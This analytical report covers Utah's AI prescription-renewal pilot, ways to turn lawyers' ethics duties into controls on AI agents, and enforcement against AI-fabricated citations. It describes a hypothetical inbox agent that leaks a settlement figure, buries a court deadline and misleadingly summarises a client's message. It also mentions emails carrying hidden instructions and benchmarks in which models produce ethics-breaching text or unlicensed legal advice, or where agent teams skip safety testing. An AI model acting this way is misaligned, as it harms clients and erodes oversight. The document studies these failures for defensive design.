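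Holding developers liable benefits the physicians the AMA represents, but developers can often see errors across thousands of patients, whereas one physician might see a single odd case and dismiss it. The policy is harder to defend given the AMA's demand that physicians direct autonomous tools, because a developer could argue that whoever directs a tool should answer for what it does.

### Utah's legal waiver

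In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state requirements for companies that want to test AI. In October 2025 the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot. The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* mentions two earlier agreements, one on a mental health app for teenagers and one on software that helps diagnose dental conditions.

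In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the licensing division promises not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms, though the AI itself gets no licence. It also promises not to discipline clinicians working for Doctronic merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, if they relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient.

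The division has promised not to discipline physicians for leaving renewal decisions to the software, even when the renewals carry their names. This removes the threat of discipline on which professional ethics opinions depend. A physician who personally reviews and approves a renewal may still be open to discipline, because she has done more than lend her name.

The agreement also adapts the telemedicine test to this product. Utah's telehealth statute requires a provider to establish a relationship with a new patient and obtain a history before prescribing. Without that relationship, the provider may not prescribe based on an online questionnaire alone. The agreement treats the AI as meeting these requirements if it follows an agreed procedure, but does not exempt it from meeting the same standards as traditional care.

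Privacy law still applies, injured patients can still sue Doctronic, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason. A state cannot waive federal law. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

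Supporters of the pilot point to the problems patients already have with renewals. Pharmacists generally cannot renew a prescription that has run out, and a patient who goes without blood-pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment is also at risk. Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who sits on the state's healthcare AI advisory group, thinks the pilot deserves analysis rather than outright dismissal. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello notes that patients who email for a renewal are asking an overloaded prescriber for unpaid work, and that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time.

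### How a renewal works

The agreement sets out the procedure:

1. Doctronic tells the patient that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data, and where they can complain.
2. The patient creates a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
3. The patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the name, drug and dose.
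4. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
5. The AI asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new medical problems and any laboratory tests that were due.
6. The AI applies clinical guidelines, then either authorises the renewal or refers the case to a physician.

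Renewals last 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a new drug, change the treatment or renew controlled substances. Patients must see a clinician in person or by video after a limited number of renewals. They can ask for a human review at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

The original list of 192 drugs includes vitamin D, antidepressants, contraceptives, the blood thinner apixaban and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone that requires periodic blood tests. The procedure relies largely on patients to report whether they had those tests and what has changed since their last visit.

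In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the health record kept by the patient's in-person provider. The office compared the advantages of access with the information clinicians normally have when they renew prescriptions, which is a fairer standard than a perfect record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical licensing board list improved health record requirements among the changes to the pilot. The state also removed one drug from the pilot's list.

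### Human review and early results

Under the agreement, physicians review less of the AI's work as the pilot grows.

| Phase | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement lists rates to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score the system must reach before the next phase. Its terms can also change if the office's director approves an amendment in writing. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample only 10% of cases in phase two. If so, most patients in that phase will not get the review that the agreement provided for.

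Even full review of 250 patients is unlikely to reveal a rare but dangerous mistake. If the AI made such a mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, and each patient had one renewal, the chance that none would occur in phase one would be 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%. After another 1,000 patients, the chance that none had occurred would fall to about 29%. Reviewing a 10% sample in phase two would give reviewers far fewer chances to see one than full review would.

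In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the others, the reviewer asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, and reviewers thought 31% of these referrals were overly cautious.

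Out of 100 requests, the AI would have renewed about two that neither physician approved and referred about nine unnecessarily. More information might have justified some of those renewals, but in phase three they would normally go straight to the pharmacy.

The review method slightly inflates the figures. A second physician checked only the cases where the first disagreed with the AI, which could raise the approval rate from 91% but never lower it. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. The physicians also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it had failed to ask something important.

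According to the State of Utah, physicians reviewing renewals agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the AI handles ordinary cases much as Doctronic's physicians would, but it doesn't show how often the AI misses something that the physicians would also miss.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's three-month update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with reviewers as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

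In a June letter to the licensing board, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement rates alone cannot establish that the tool is safe to use independently. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence about missed problems, wrong approvals and denials, and differences between patient groups. Before launch, Doctronic had relied on its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. Those patients had new complaints, whereas renewals largely involve spotting slow changes in existing conditions.

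Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing the overly cautious referrals. That would help patients who were turned away unnecessarily. But the first results would then come from a more cautious system than the one in use, and physicians would need to check the adjusted version before anyone relied on them.

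### The licensing board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, because a physician may need to adjust the dose or check for side effects and new drug interactions. Without that assessment, patients might stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment "for months or years".

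Doctronic's proposal, by contrast, said clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, or after asking a standard set of questions. Both accounts may be accurate, because the board was describing what a careful physician should do and the company was describing what busy physicians often do. The AI may therefore improve on a rushed renewal but still fall short of the reassessment the board expects.

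The state replied the next day and refused to suspend the pilot. The heads of the licensing division and the AI office pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also criticised the board for acting outside a public meeting. Eleven of its 14 members had signed the letter.

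The officials described the board as serving "in an advisory capacity". In Utah the division, not the medical board, licenses and disciplines physicians. The physicians on the board could recommend a suspension but not order one.

The state's reply was persuasive about the risk to patients at the time. It was weaker on the board's longer-term concern, because it relied on a safeguard that the plan would later remove. The board's complaint about being left out also had some merit, because Doctronic's proposal had presented the pilot as a chance for "the state medical board" to learn and craft policy, yet the board heard about it after launch.

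The objection had some effect. The AI office set up a joint working group with the board, and the state asked its members to help evaluate the pilot's data and about 40 new proposals. The board may also have influenced the independent evaluation and the changes on health records, although the state had other critics and its own data to consider.

### What a profession can still do

The waiver removes much of the profession's usual influence over the software, because the division has promised not to discipline the clinicians whose names the software uses. A new ethics opinion that physicians should review every renewal would not change that promise, but it might lead some physicians to refuse to work for Doctronic, which needs physicians to handle the cases its AI refers.

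The waiver does not cover the pharmacists who fill the prescriptions, and they keep their own licences and duties. In phase three, a pharmacist will often be the only licensed professional to see a renewal before the patient takes the drug. A pharmacy board could advise its licensees on when to question an AI's renewal. But a pharmacist sees only the prescription and the pharmacy's records, and has little time to work out what the patient and the AI said to each other.

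Civil courts can also hold Doctronic to professional standards. If a harmed patient sues, the court will need to know what a careful prescriber would have done, and the lawyers may use medical guidelines and expert physicians to show it. This gives Doctronic a reason to follow professional standards even where the division has agreed not to enforce them. But a lawsuit comes only after an injury, and the patient needs evidence. The agreement requires the system to log its decisions, but exempts the AI from the telehealth statute's duty to make medical records available to patients.

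The profession can also appeal to other regulators. On 30 July 2026 Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, and ten other organisations asked the FSMB to urge state boards to oppose AI renewals pending further review. They wanted a licensed clinician to remain accountable for each decision and records to be detailed enough for a board to investigate. Boards should also require evidence of when physicians override the software, because overworked physicians may approve whatever it suggests. The letter cites legal scholars who think such systems are probably medical devices, which would make them the FDA's responsibility.

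Utah has so far expanded the programme, approving three more pilots in October. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists them as first prescriptions for acne, further prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. The acne system, from Nolla Health, goes beyond Doctronic's because it chooses a treatment instead of continuing one. It will have three stages of physician review and cost patients from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The three pilots could ultimately operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

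Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that two established healthcare institutions, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, have also signed contracts with the state to test tools and report back. Physicians there could have more influence over how those tools work than the licensing board had over Doctronic's tool, because a hospital can refuse to use a product its staff distrust.

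### Should an AI system hold a licence?

Utah's waivers are temporary. Doctronic's lasts 12 months from October 2025 and may be extended once, by up to a year, so the state will eventually have to decide what should replace such agreements. It has suggested four long-term models. In the first three, AI would work under a physician's supervision, be validated in structured clinical trials, or be monitored continuously while in use. The fourth is based on the stages of a physician's career. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division could then take enforcement action against it.

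Tyroch's resolution cites two other proposals to let AI prescribe in its own right. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would apply to AI that the FDA has approved. Model legislation from the Cicero Institute, a Texas policy organisation, provides for an "autonomous artificial intelligence provider". Tyroch wants the AMA to draft laws to stop such developments, including one to prevent the FSMB from enabling independent licences for AI.

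A licence could close the gap that the Utah waiver opened. A regulator could test a system before patients use it, limit the conditions it treats, and require reports of harm. If the system proved unsafe, the regulator could suspend it for every patient in the state at once, which it can't do when hundreds of physicians share a bad habit. The risk of losing the licence would also give the company a reason to keep the system safe. Licensing might also help people in rural Utah, where many counties have too few primary care physicians.

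Opponents doubt that professional licensing suits software. Public Citizen argues that no AI system assumes professional ethical duties, and that terms such as "AI doctor" may lead patients to believe otherwise. Unlike a physician, software can also change substantially after its examination, and it does not fear losing a career. If a state revoked a system's licence, the company might release a slightly different version under a new name.

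A company could hold a licence for a particular version of its AI, with a new review after any substantial change. That would answer several of these objections, but the licence would resemble a medical device approval more than a physician's licence. The medical board would also need engineers and access to the company's data, or it could not inspect the tool any better than the physician can.

The AMA has not settled on an answer. Its delegates insisted in June that physicians must direct autonomous AI, but also ordered a study of "emerging concepts around the regulation and licensure" of such systems. The FSMB has set up a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines for the state boards. The workgroup will concentrate on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision, and will examine programmes like Utah's, according to *Federation of State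 Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*. State boards may adopt or ignore its recommendations, and a state whose AI office can waive licensing rules could waive the new ones too.

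## Turning professional duties into requirements on an AI agent

A regulator may one day examine AI systems before professionals rely on them. Until then, a lawyer who connects an agent to her mailbox has to turn each of her duties into something the software must do or must be unable to do.

The calendar agent in the proposed Florida opinion is a good test case. In the passage Robert quotes, it could assign separate helper agents to the lawyer's email, meetings and agendas. The New York State Bar Association guidelines cover recording, conflicts of interest and AI agents under separate headings, and this one product falls under all three.

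### A Monday morning with the agent

Suppose a lawyer in a three-person employment practice tells the agent on Sunday evening to keep her inbox and calendar in order. By Monday at nine, its helpers have done the following:

- The email helper has archived 50 messages as unimportant, including a court notice that brings a filing deadline forward.
- It has also answered a stranger who wants to sue her employer, and asked her to explain what happened. One of the lawyer's partners represents the employer.
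- The agenda helper has written "client will accept $80,000" in the notes of a calendar invitation for Thursday's settlement meeting. The invitation has gone to everyone on the last email thread, including the opposing lawyer and his client.
- The recording helper has joined a client call and started transcribing before anyone mentioned it.
- A client wrote at 2:14 a.m. that the lawyer should "just take whatever they're offering", because he couldn't do this any more. The email helper has summarised his message as "Client authorises settlement".

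No helper malfunctioned. Each carried out a plausible version of a vague task.

### Controls in software and instructions to the model

The language model inside an agent can only produce text. To send an email, it writes a request that names a tool, a recipient and a message, and an ordinary program around the model carries out the request or refuses it. A firm can put a limit in that program, so that the limit applies whatever the model writes. The firm can also put the limit in the model's instructions, which the model usually follows, but not always.

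Instructions can also fail to reach a helper. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) used a system in which each agent had its own conversation history and learned about the others' work only through messages and shared files. In such a system, an instruction like "do not contact the client" reaches a helper only if someone passes it on.

The two kinds of limit also need different amounts of testing. If the program blocks the agent from opening a file because the agent lacks permission, it will do so every time until someone changes the settings. If a model follows an instruction in all 50 trials, its true failure rate could still be nearly 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

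The firm can limit the agent's access with a login that opens only certain folders, so the model never receives the rest and cannot leak it. Limiting access by matter is fairly easy for stored files, because most firms already sort them by client. It is harder for a mailbox, because new messages arrive unsorted and something has to read them all. One solution is to use a separate agent that reads and sorts every new message but has no tool for sending anything. Each of the other agents can then open only one matter, so an email with hidden instructions could expose one client's files at most. Many agents also keep notes between sessions, and the firm has to separate these by matter too.

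The firm chooses how long the provider may store client text and whether the provider may train on it, but the provider's systems carry out those choices, and the firm cannot observe them doing so.

**Approval gates.** The program holds an action until a named person releases it. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), an article from the legal software company Filevine, recommends that no agent email a client, opposing counsel or a court "without a human release click". The gate has to cover every channel that can send information outside the firm. On Monday the settlement figure left the firm in a calendar invitation, which a rule covering only email would have missed. The approval should also apply to the exact text, recipients and attachments on the lawyer's screen, and lapse if the agent changes any of them.

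Gates let fewer mistakes through when software has already removed the obvious ones. Suppose the agent prepares 60 outgoing messages a day and one in 200 has the wrong recipient. Over 220 working days, that makes 66 misaddressed messages. A lawyer who missed two thirds of them, as physicians did with erroneous AI-drafted replies, would release 44. If the program first stopped nine in ten by blocking addresses that don't belong to the matter, about seven would reach her and she would release four or five.

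Under the proposed Florida opinion, lawyers should tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program. A firm can instruct the model to identify itself, or have the mail program add a fixed disclosure to everything the agent sends. The fixed disclosure is more dependable. But if a lawyer reads, edits and releases a draft under her own name, the client is arguably communicating with her, and the disclosure might mislead him.

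The program keeps an action log of each file the agent opens, each message it sends and each helper it creates, with the time and the name of whoever approved the action. Filevine's article recommends that firms also save the "reasoning log" of high-stakes tasks in the client's permanent file, so that they can prove how the AI reached its conclusion. The reasoning log is weaker evidence than the action log because the model writes it. Both logs contain client information and need the same protection as the rest of the file.

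**Written instructions.** A December 2025 proposal from the law firm Akerman would rely much more heavily on instructions. It would give legal agents "free range to perform tasks" under ten commandments, because the firm argues that denying agents information or tasks would undermine their potential. The commandments include accepting prompts only from the attorney, never impersonating a human, and not hallucinating. Akerman concedes that current technology cannot guarantee compliance and calls the commandments aspirational.

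An inbox agent reads strangers' emails alongside the lawyer's instructions, so telling it to accept prompts only from the lawyer may well fail when an email contains hidden instructions. A block on outgoing mail would still work. Instructions remain useful for behaviour that permissions can't express, such as noticing that a client sounds confused.

### The duties in a table

In the table, the deployer is the firm and the licensee is the individual lawyer, though a sole practitioner is both. Rule numbers refer to the Model Rules unless the row names a state.

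| Duty | Behaviour it implies | Control | Test that would show a breach | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality between matters (1.6) | A helper on one matter cannot open another's files | Access limited by matter | Plant an invented name in one matter and ask about it in another | Provider builds it, deployer sets it |
| Confidentiality towards outsiders (1.6) | No message, invitation or link leaves the firm unreviewed | Approval gate | Request an email to a test address and see whether it arrives unapproved | Provider builds it, deployer turns it on, licensee approves |
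| Confidentiality at the provider (1.6) | The provider deletes client text on time and does not train on it | Retention and training settings, contract terms | An outside audit; the firm cannot test this itself | Provider, at the deployer's request |
| Client's limits on AI (1.2, 1.4) | The agent stays out of matters where the client refuses AI | Block on those matters | Search for a document from a blocked matter | Licensee reports the refusal, deployer sets the block |
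| Honesty towards courts (3.3) | The agent never files anything or writes to a court | No filing password, block on court addresses | Ask it to confirm a date with a test "court" address | Deployer |
| No contact with represented opponents (4.2) | The agent never writes to an opponent who has a lawyer | Blocked addresses for each matter | Have it reply to a thread that includes the opponent | Licensee supplies names, deployer blocks them |
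| Honesty about AI and recording (7.1, 8.4) | People know when software is writing or recording | Fixed label; recording stays off until someone enters consent | Start a test call with no consent entered | Provider builds it, deployer sets it, licensee obtains consent |
| Reasonable fees (1.5) | No bill charges for hours that nobody worked | No permission to enter time; log of AI costs by matter | Compare bills with the log | Deployer and licensee |
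| Diligence (1.3) | No deadline or client question disappears | No permission to archive or delete; court and client mail stays in view | Plant test notices that contain deadlines | Deployer sets it, licensee reads the mail |
| Conflicts of interest (1.7, 1.18) | The agent asks for names before facts and stops at a match | Fixed reply, search of the firm's conflicts system | Send an enquiry about a client's subsidiary | Deployer sets it, licensee decides |
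| No discrimination (California 8.4.1) | Similar enquiries get similar priority | Fixed sorting criteria | Send pairs of enquiries that differ only in the sender's name | Deployer |
| Client's capacity to decide (1.14) | The lawyer sees the client's own words and decides | Instruction to pass on the original message | No dependable test | Licensee |

The rows on client limits and fees draw on the State Bar of California's guidance. California lawyers must follow a client's instructions that restrict AI use, and hourly bills must reflect time actually spent. A firm may pass on AI costs incurred specifically for one matter, but it needs the client's informed written consent to add a markup. An agent that fills in timesheets from the calendar could easily bill an hour for a meeting that ended after twenty minutes.

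Lawyers in Florida have another reason to keep the filing password from an agent. State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule* reports that a lawyer's signature on a pleading there now represents that she verified its legal authorities, including any that AI produced. An agent with the password could sign for her and make that statement without her involvement.

A firm's own promises can also create requirements. MyShingle's *NYSBA Weighs In on AI Call Recording* (2025) offers a sample clause for engagement letters in which the firm promises to notify clients before every recording and to give them access to any transcripts or summaries. A firm that uses the clause needs a notetaker that doesn't start recording until the client has been notified, and a retention setting that doesn't delete the transcript before the client asks for it.

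### Tests of models against professional codes

A firm that relies on a model's own behaviour as a control needs to know how models behave. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 3,433 requests generated from 15 Russian codes of professional ethics. Each request asks for a text that would breach a specific clause, such as a procurement officer's justification for choosing a supplier. Each is paired with a legitimate request involving the same setting and people, to identify models that refuse everything. A second AI model judged the answers, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of human specialists.

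Eleven of the 14 combinations of model and reasoning mode produced the offending text for most requests, usually without a warning. When a model warned the user, it still supplied the text nearly three times in four. A lawyer therefore cannot assume that an agent that gives a warning has withheld the text.

The models did best on clauses that protect confidential information. Weaker models followed prohibitions twice as often as obligations, which suggests wording instructions as prohibitions where possible. Turning on reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers, lowered compliance in two of the three models tested, so a firm should not assume that reasoning makes a model safer.

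In these tests the user asked for the breach, whereas Monday's lawyer asked only for a tidy inbox. The benchmark also covers a small part of professional ethics. The researchers read 745 clauses and found that a written answer alone could breach only 155 of them, about one in five. An agent can breach more, because it acts on what it writes. For example, a settlement figure that is harmless in a private draft is damaging when the agent includes it in an invitation.

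Incoming email can also prompt an agent to give legal advice. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, turned 65 court decisions on unlicensed practice into test conversations. Each began with a person's legal problem, followed by three requests for help that courts reserve for lawyers, such as drafting a legal document. An automated classifier found such help in 58.4% of 26,910 responses from 23 models. The Oregon State Bar opinion tells lawyers to make sure that their chatbots do not attempt legal advice, and a firm that relies on the model to refuse will often fail to meet that requirement.

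Four lawyers also reviewed a sample of the conversations. They were more troubled by the models' failure to ask for essential facts than by invented authorities.

### When several agents share the work

Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, a managing agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both. At the stated prices, that budget pays for treating at most 14 of the 100 test patients, 28 of whom had sepsis.

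With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to limit misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models. A good result from one agent, or from a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave in a law office.

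The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed sick patients, or to fix the problem once they had found it. When the researchers controlled for these behaviours, the single agents' average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. The evidence for this explanation was weaker for the news recommender, where the behaviours clearly accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

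The most reliable way to close the gap was to give the whole team a written safety specification and make one agent responsible for the safety of the complete system, with freedom to change any part of it. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when their instructions stressed safety. On the sepsis task, telling every agent that it was personally responsible and requiring agents to report concerns to the manager were also unreliable.

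The law firm's agenda helper might similarly leave the $80,000 figure for someone else to deal with. The firm could assign one helper to check the whole invitation, including its notes and recipients, and to hold it if anything looks wrong. That helper would still be a model following instructions, and the experiments covered only Claude models doing software and consulting work. It could catch mistakes before the invitation reaches the lawyer for approval, but it should not replace the lawyer's approval.

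### Duties that a firm can specify

A firm can fully specify a duty when a program can check, without interpreting the case, whether the agent has violated it. One example is "Do not file without approval", because the program can check whether a request files a document and whether a lawyer has released that document. The same is true of keeping client matters separate and leaving recording off until someone has logged consent.

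An agent's compliance with some duties depends on lists that people must keep up to date. For example, the ban on contacting a represented opponent covers anyone the lawyer knows has a lawyer in the matter. If an opponent hires a lawyer on Tuesday and nobody adds his address to the agent's block list, the agent may write to him on Wednesday without violating any of its settings.

### Conflicts of interest

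A law firm's receptionist usually asks a prospective client who the opposing party is before hearing the details of the case, because those details can disqualify the firm from representing an existing client.

Someone who emails a lawyer uninvited generally does not become a prospective client, because she has no reason to think the lawyer is willing to discuss her case. On Monday the email helper gave the sender a reason by asking what had happened. A fixed reply asking only for the names of the people and companies involved would have avoided this. The helper could then have searched the conflicts system for those names and held any further messages until a human cleared the enquiry.

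A search for names catches the employer but may miss its subsidiary, or an opponent who has married and changed her name. It also misses conflicts that involve no shared names, as when a firm argues for one client that a type of employment contract is invalid and for another that it is valid. A model could find some of these by reading the files, but it would need broad access to them, and confidentiality is a reason to limit that access. A lawyer must still decide whether the clients' interests really conflict and whether to ask for their consent.

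Filevine's article divides tasks into green, yellow and red, and places intake routing in green, where agents can run freely. In its example, an agent identifies a new lead, creates a folder and flags the lead for a conflicts check. The article rates the ethical stakes as low because the agent exercises no legal judgment. That understates the risk, because before the conflicts check the agent has already read the message and filed its contents where others in the firm may see them. It would be safer to put any message from a stranger in yellow, where a human approves the result.

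An agent that sorts enquiries can also discriminate. The California guidance warns about bias in screening clients and says that multiple agents can make it worse. The paired test in the table would show whether the agent treats two names differently, but not whether its criteria are fair. An agent that puts high earners first could pass that test and still disadvantage some groups.

### Whether a client is fit to decide

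Under Rule 1.2, the client who wrote at 2:14 a.m. decides whether to settle, and his lawyer must respect that decision. Rule 1.14 sometimes allows a lawyer to take protective steps when a client's ability to make considered decisions is diminished. This client may have thought about the offer for weeks and finally had enough, or he may be in a crisis. A lawyer who knew him would probably phone to find out which.

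A model might well detect the client's distress, but many clients in an employment practice are distressed, and most of them can still make decisions. No alert threshold would separate those who can decide from those who can't, because that depends on what the client understands, how he usually behaves, and how he responds when someone explains the offer again.

The firm can still forbid the agent to act on any message about settling or ending a case, and require it to show the lawyer the original. The summary "Client authorises settlement" was narrowly accurate, but it left out the message's time and wording, which would have made her call the client.

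### Contracts, product tiers and usage policies

Many of the controls in the table exist only if the provider builds them. In *Opinion 24-1* (2024), the Florida Bar expects lawyers to research a program's policies on data retention, data sharing and self-learning. A large firm can go further and negotiate contract terms, such as data deletion after 30 days, notice before the provider changes the model, copies of the action logs, and an annual audit. The provider must then meet those terms, even though the lawyer's conduct rules do not bind it.

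Most buyers choose between product tiers instead. In 2024, when the New York City Bar distinguished closed systems from tools that share inputs, the closed systems typically came from legal technology companies, according to New York Daily Record (2024). The same provider may now sell both a consumer subscription and a business version with stronger promises, so a lawyer can't rely on the brand name alone and has to check which contract covers her account.

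Courts can reinforce these distinctions. The Florida Bar Business Law Section's *Before You Prompt* describes *Morgan v. V2X*, in which a federal court in Colorado ordered a litigant in March 2026 to identify the AI tool used with confidential information. The court also barred confidential material from consumer platforms that lacked specific contractual safeguards. Such an order gives providers a reason to put the safeguards in their standard terms, because customers whose contracts lack them cannot use the product with confidential material in the case.

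Usage policies, the provider's rules for its customers, mostly place responsibility on the customer rather than the provider. OpenAI's policies, as revised in October 2025, forbade customers from providing tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. A lawyer who approves the agent's messages satisfies that condition, but the policy gives her no tool for approving them.

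Providers also write policies for the models themselves, and these can affect every customer at once. Escher and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2023 constitution, its written principles for Claude, included an instruction to avoid appearing to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. Anthropic dropped that restriction in the 2026 version. In their tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, released before the change, gave far less legal advice than Claude Fable 5, released after it. The two models also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the policy mattered. But if a firm's agent switched from one model to the other, it could start answering clients' legal questions without anyone at the firm having changed a setting.

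Small firms have the same duties as large ones but much less influence over providers. The Alabama State Bar applies its guidance equally to sole practitioners and large firms, while acknowledging that their resources differ. A sole practitioner can gain some influence by buying from a legal software company that negotiates with the model's provider on behalf of many small firms, though she then has another company to vet. A bar association could also negotiate standard terms for its members.

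Working out which settings satisfy an opinion also takes time that small firms may not have. Ten weeks after the New York City Bar's opinion on recording client calls, Kaliner, Tully and Collins (2026) addressed this question for Microsoft's products in *Aligning Microsoft Tools With NYC Bar AI Recording Guidance*, but Law360, which published the article, charges for access. If providers published guides for their own products, small firms would not each have to work out the settings.

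If the product cannot restrict what the agent reads, a sole practitioner can limit its access herself by creating a separate mailbox for it and forwarding only the messages she wants it to handle. The agent then cannot tidy the rest of her inbox, but court notices and messages sent at 2 a.m. stay where she will see them.

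## How far the duties are enforced

A breach has consequences for a lawyer only if somebody notices it and can act on it. A sole practitioner who gives an agent her whole mailbox, with no approval gate, may therefore practise for years without facing any. An opposing lawyer has every reason to look up the cases she cites and could discover that one doesn't exist, but there may be nobody outside her office who could find out that she pasted a client's secret into a chatbot.

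### Who has to notice

| Consequence | Who has to notice the breach | What the lawyer can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Court sanction | The judge or an opponent | Money, the filing, sometimes the client's case |
| Professional discipline | Anyone willing to complain, such as a client, judge or opponent | The licence, temporarily or permanently |
| Malpractice suit | The client, who must also prove a loss | Damages |
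| Worse insurance terms | The insurer, from an application form or a claim | Higher premiums, or no cover for AI errors |
| Loss of clients | Clients and people who refer them | Income |

Courts can act fastest. In federal civil cases, judges usually rely on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs a filing certifies under this rule, after reasonable inquiry, that the legal claims are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. The rule predates ChatGPT by decades, and a judge can apply it without an ethics opinion.

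Discipline takes longer. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a lawyer who sued the city of Cleveland and in 2025 filed a brief citing four cases that did not exist. The city alerted the federal court about two weeks later. When the judge asked for copies, the lawyer sent 1,395 pages of case law without the four cases. She admitted using AI only when the judge questioned her at a hearing. In October 2025 the court imposed a $7,500 penalty and ordered her to send its decision to her client and the local bar association. The state's supreme court suspended her indefinitely for this and for misconduct in other matters on 24 November 2026, about a year and a half after she filed the brief.

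She also owes two former clients $625,000 for malpractice in a roof dispute that did not involve AI. Malpractice damages can therefore be far larger than a court's penalty, but the client must show that the lawyer's carelessness caused a loss. A client who wins despite a false citation, or never learns of a leak, has no malpractice claim.

Insurers can ask about AI when a firm applies for cover, and can charge more or exclude certain losses. Their influence is limited because most American states let lawyers practise without malpractice insurance, and policies commonly exclude fines and court sanctions.

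### False citations since *Mata v. Avianca*

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's lawyers filed a brief in New York citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, but the passenger's lawyers kept defending them after others raised questions. Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to a review of court orders by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, he based his finding of bad faith on "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court".

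Most later counts come from a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started in 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, along with some where AI use was only alleged. It includes warnings and unfinished proceedings, so its total is not a count of sanctions. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries by 23 November 2026.

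Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, used the database to count American cases by year. She found 11 in 2023 and 37 in 2024, followed by a steep rise:

| US entries | 2025 | 1 January to 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 524 | 668 |
| Self-represented litigants | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Entries with monetary sanctions | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
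| Entries with disciplinary referrals | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

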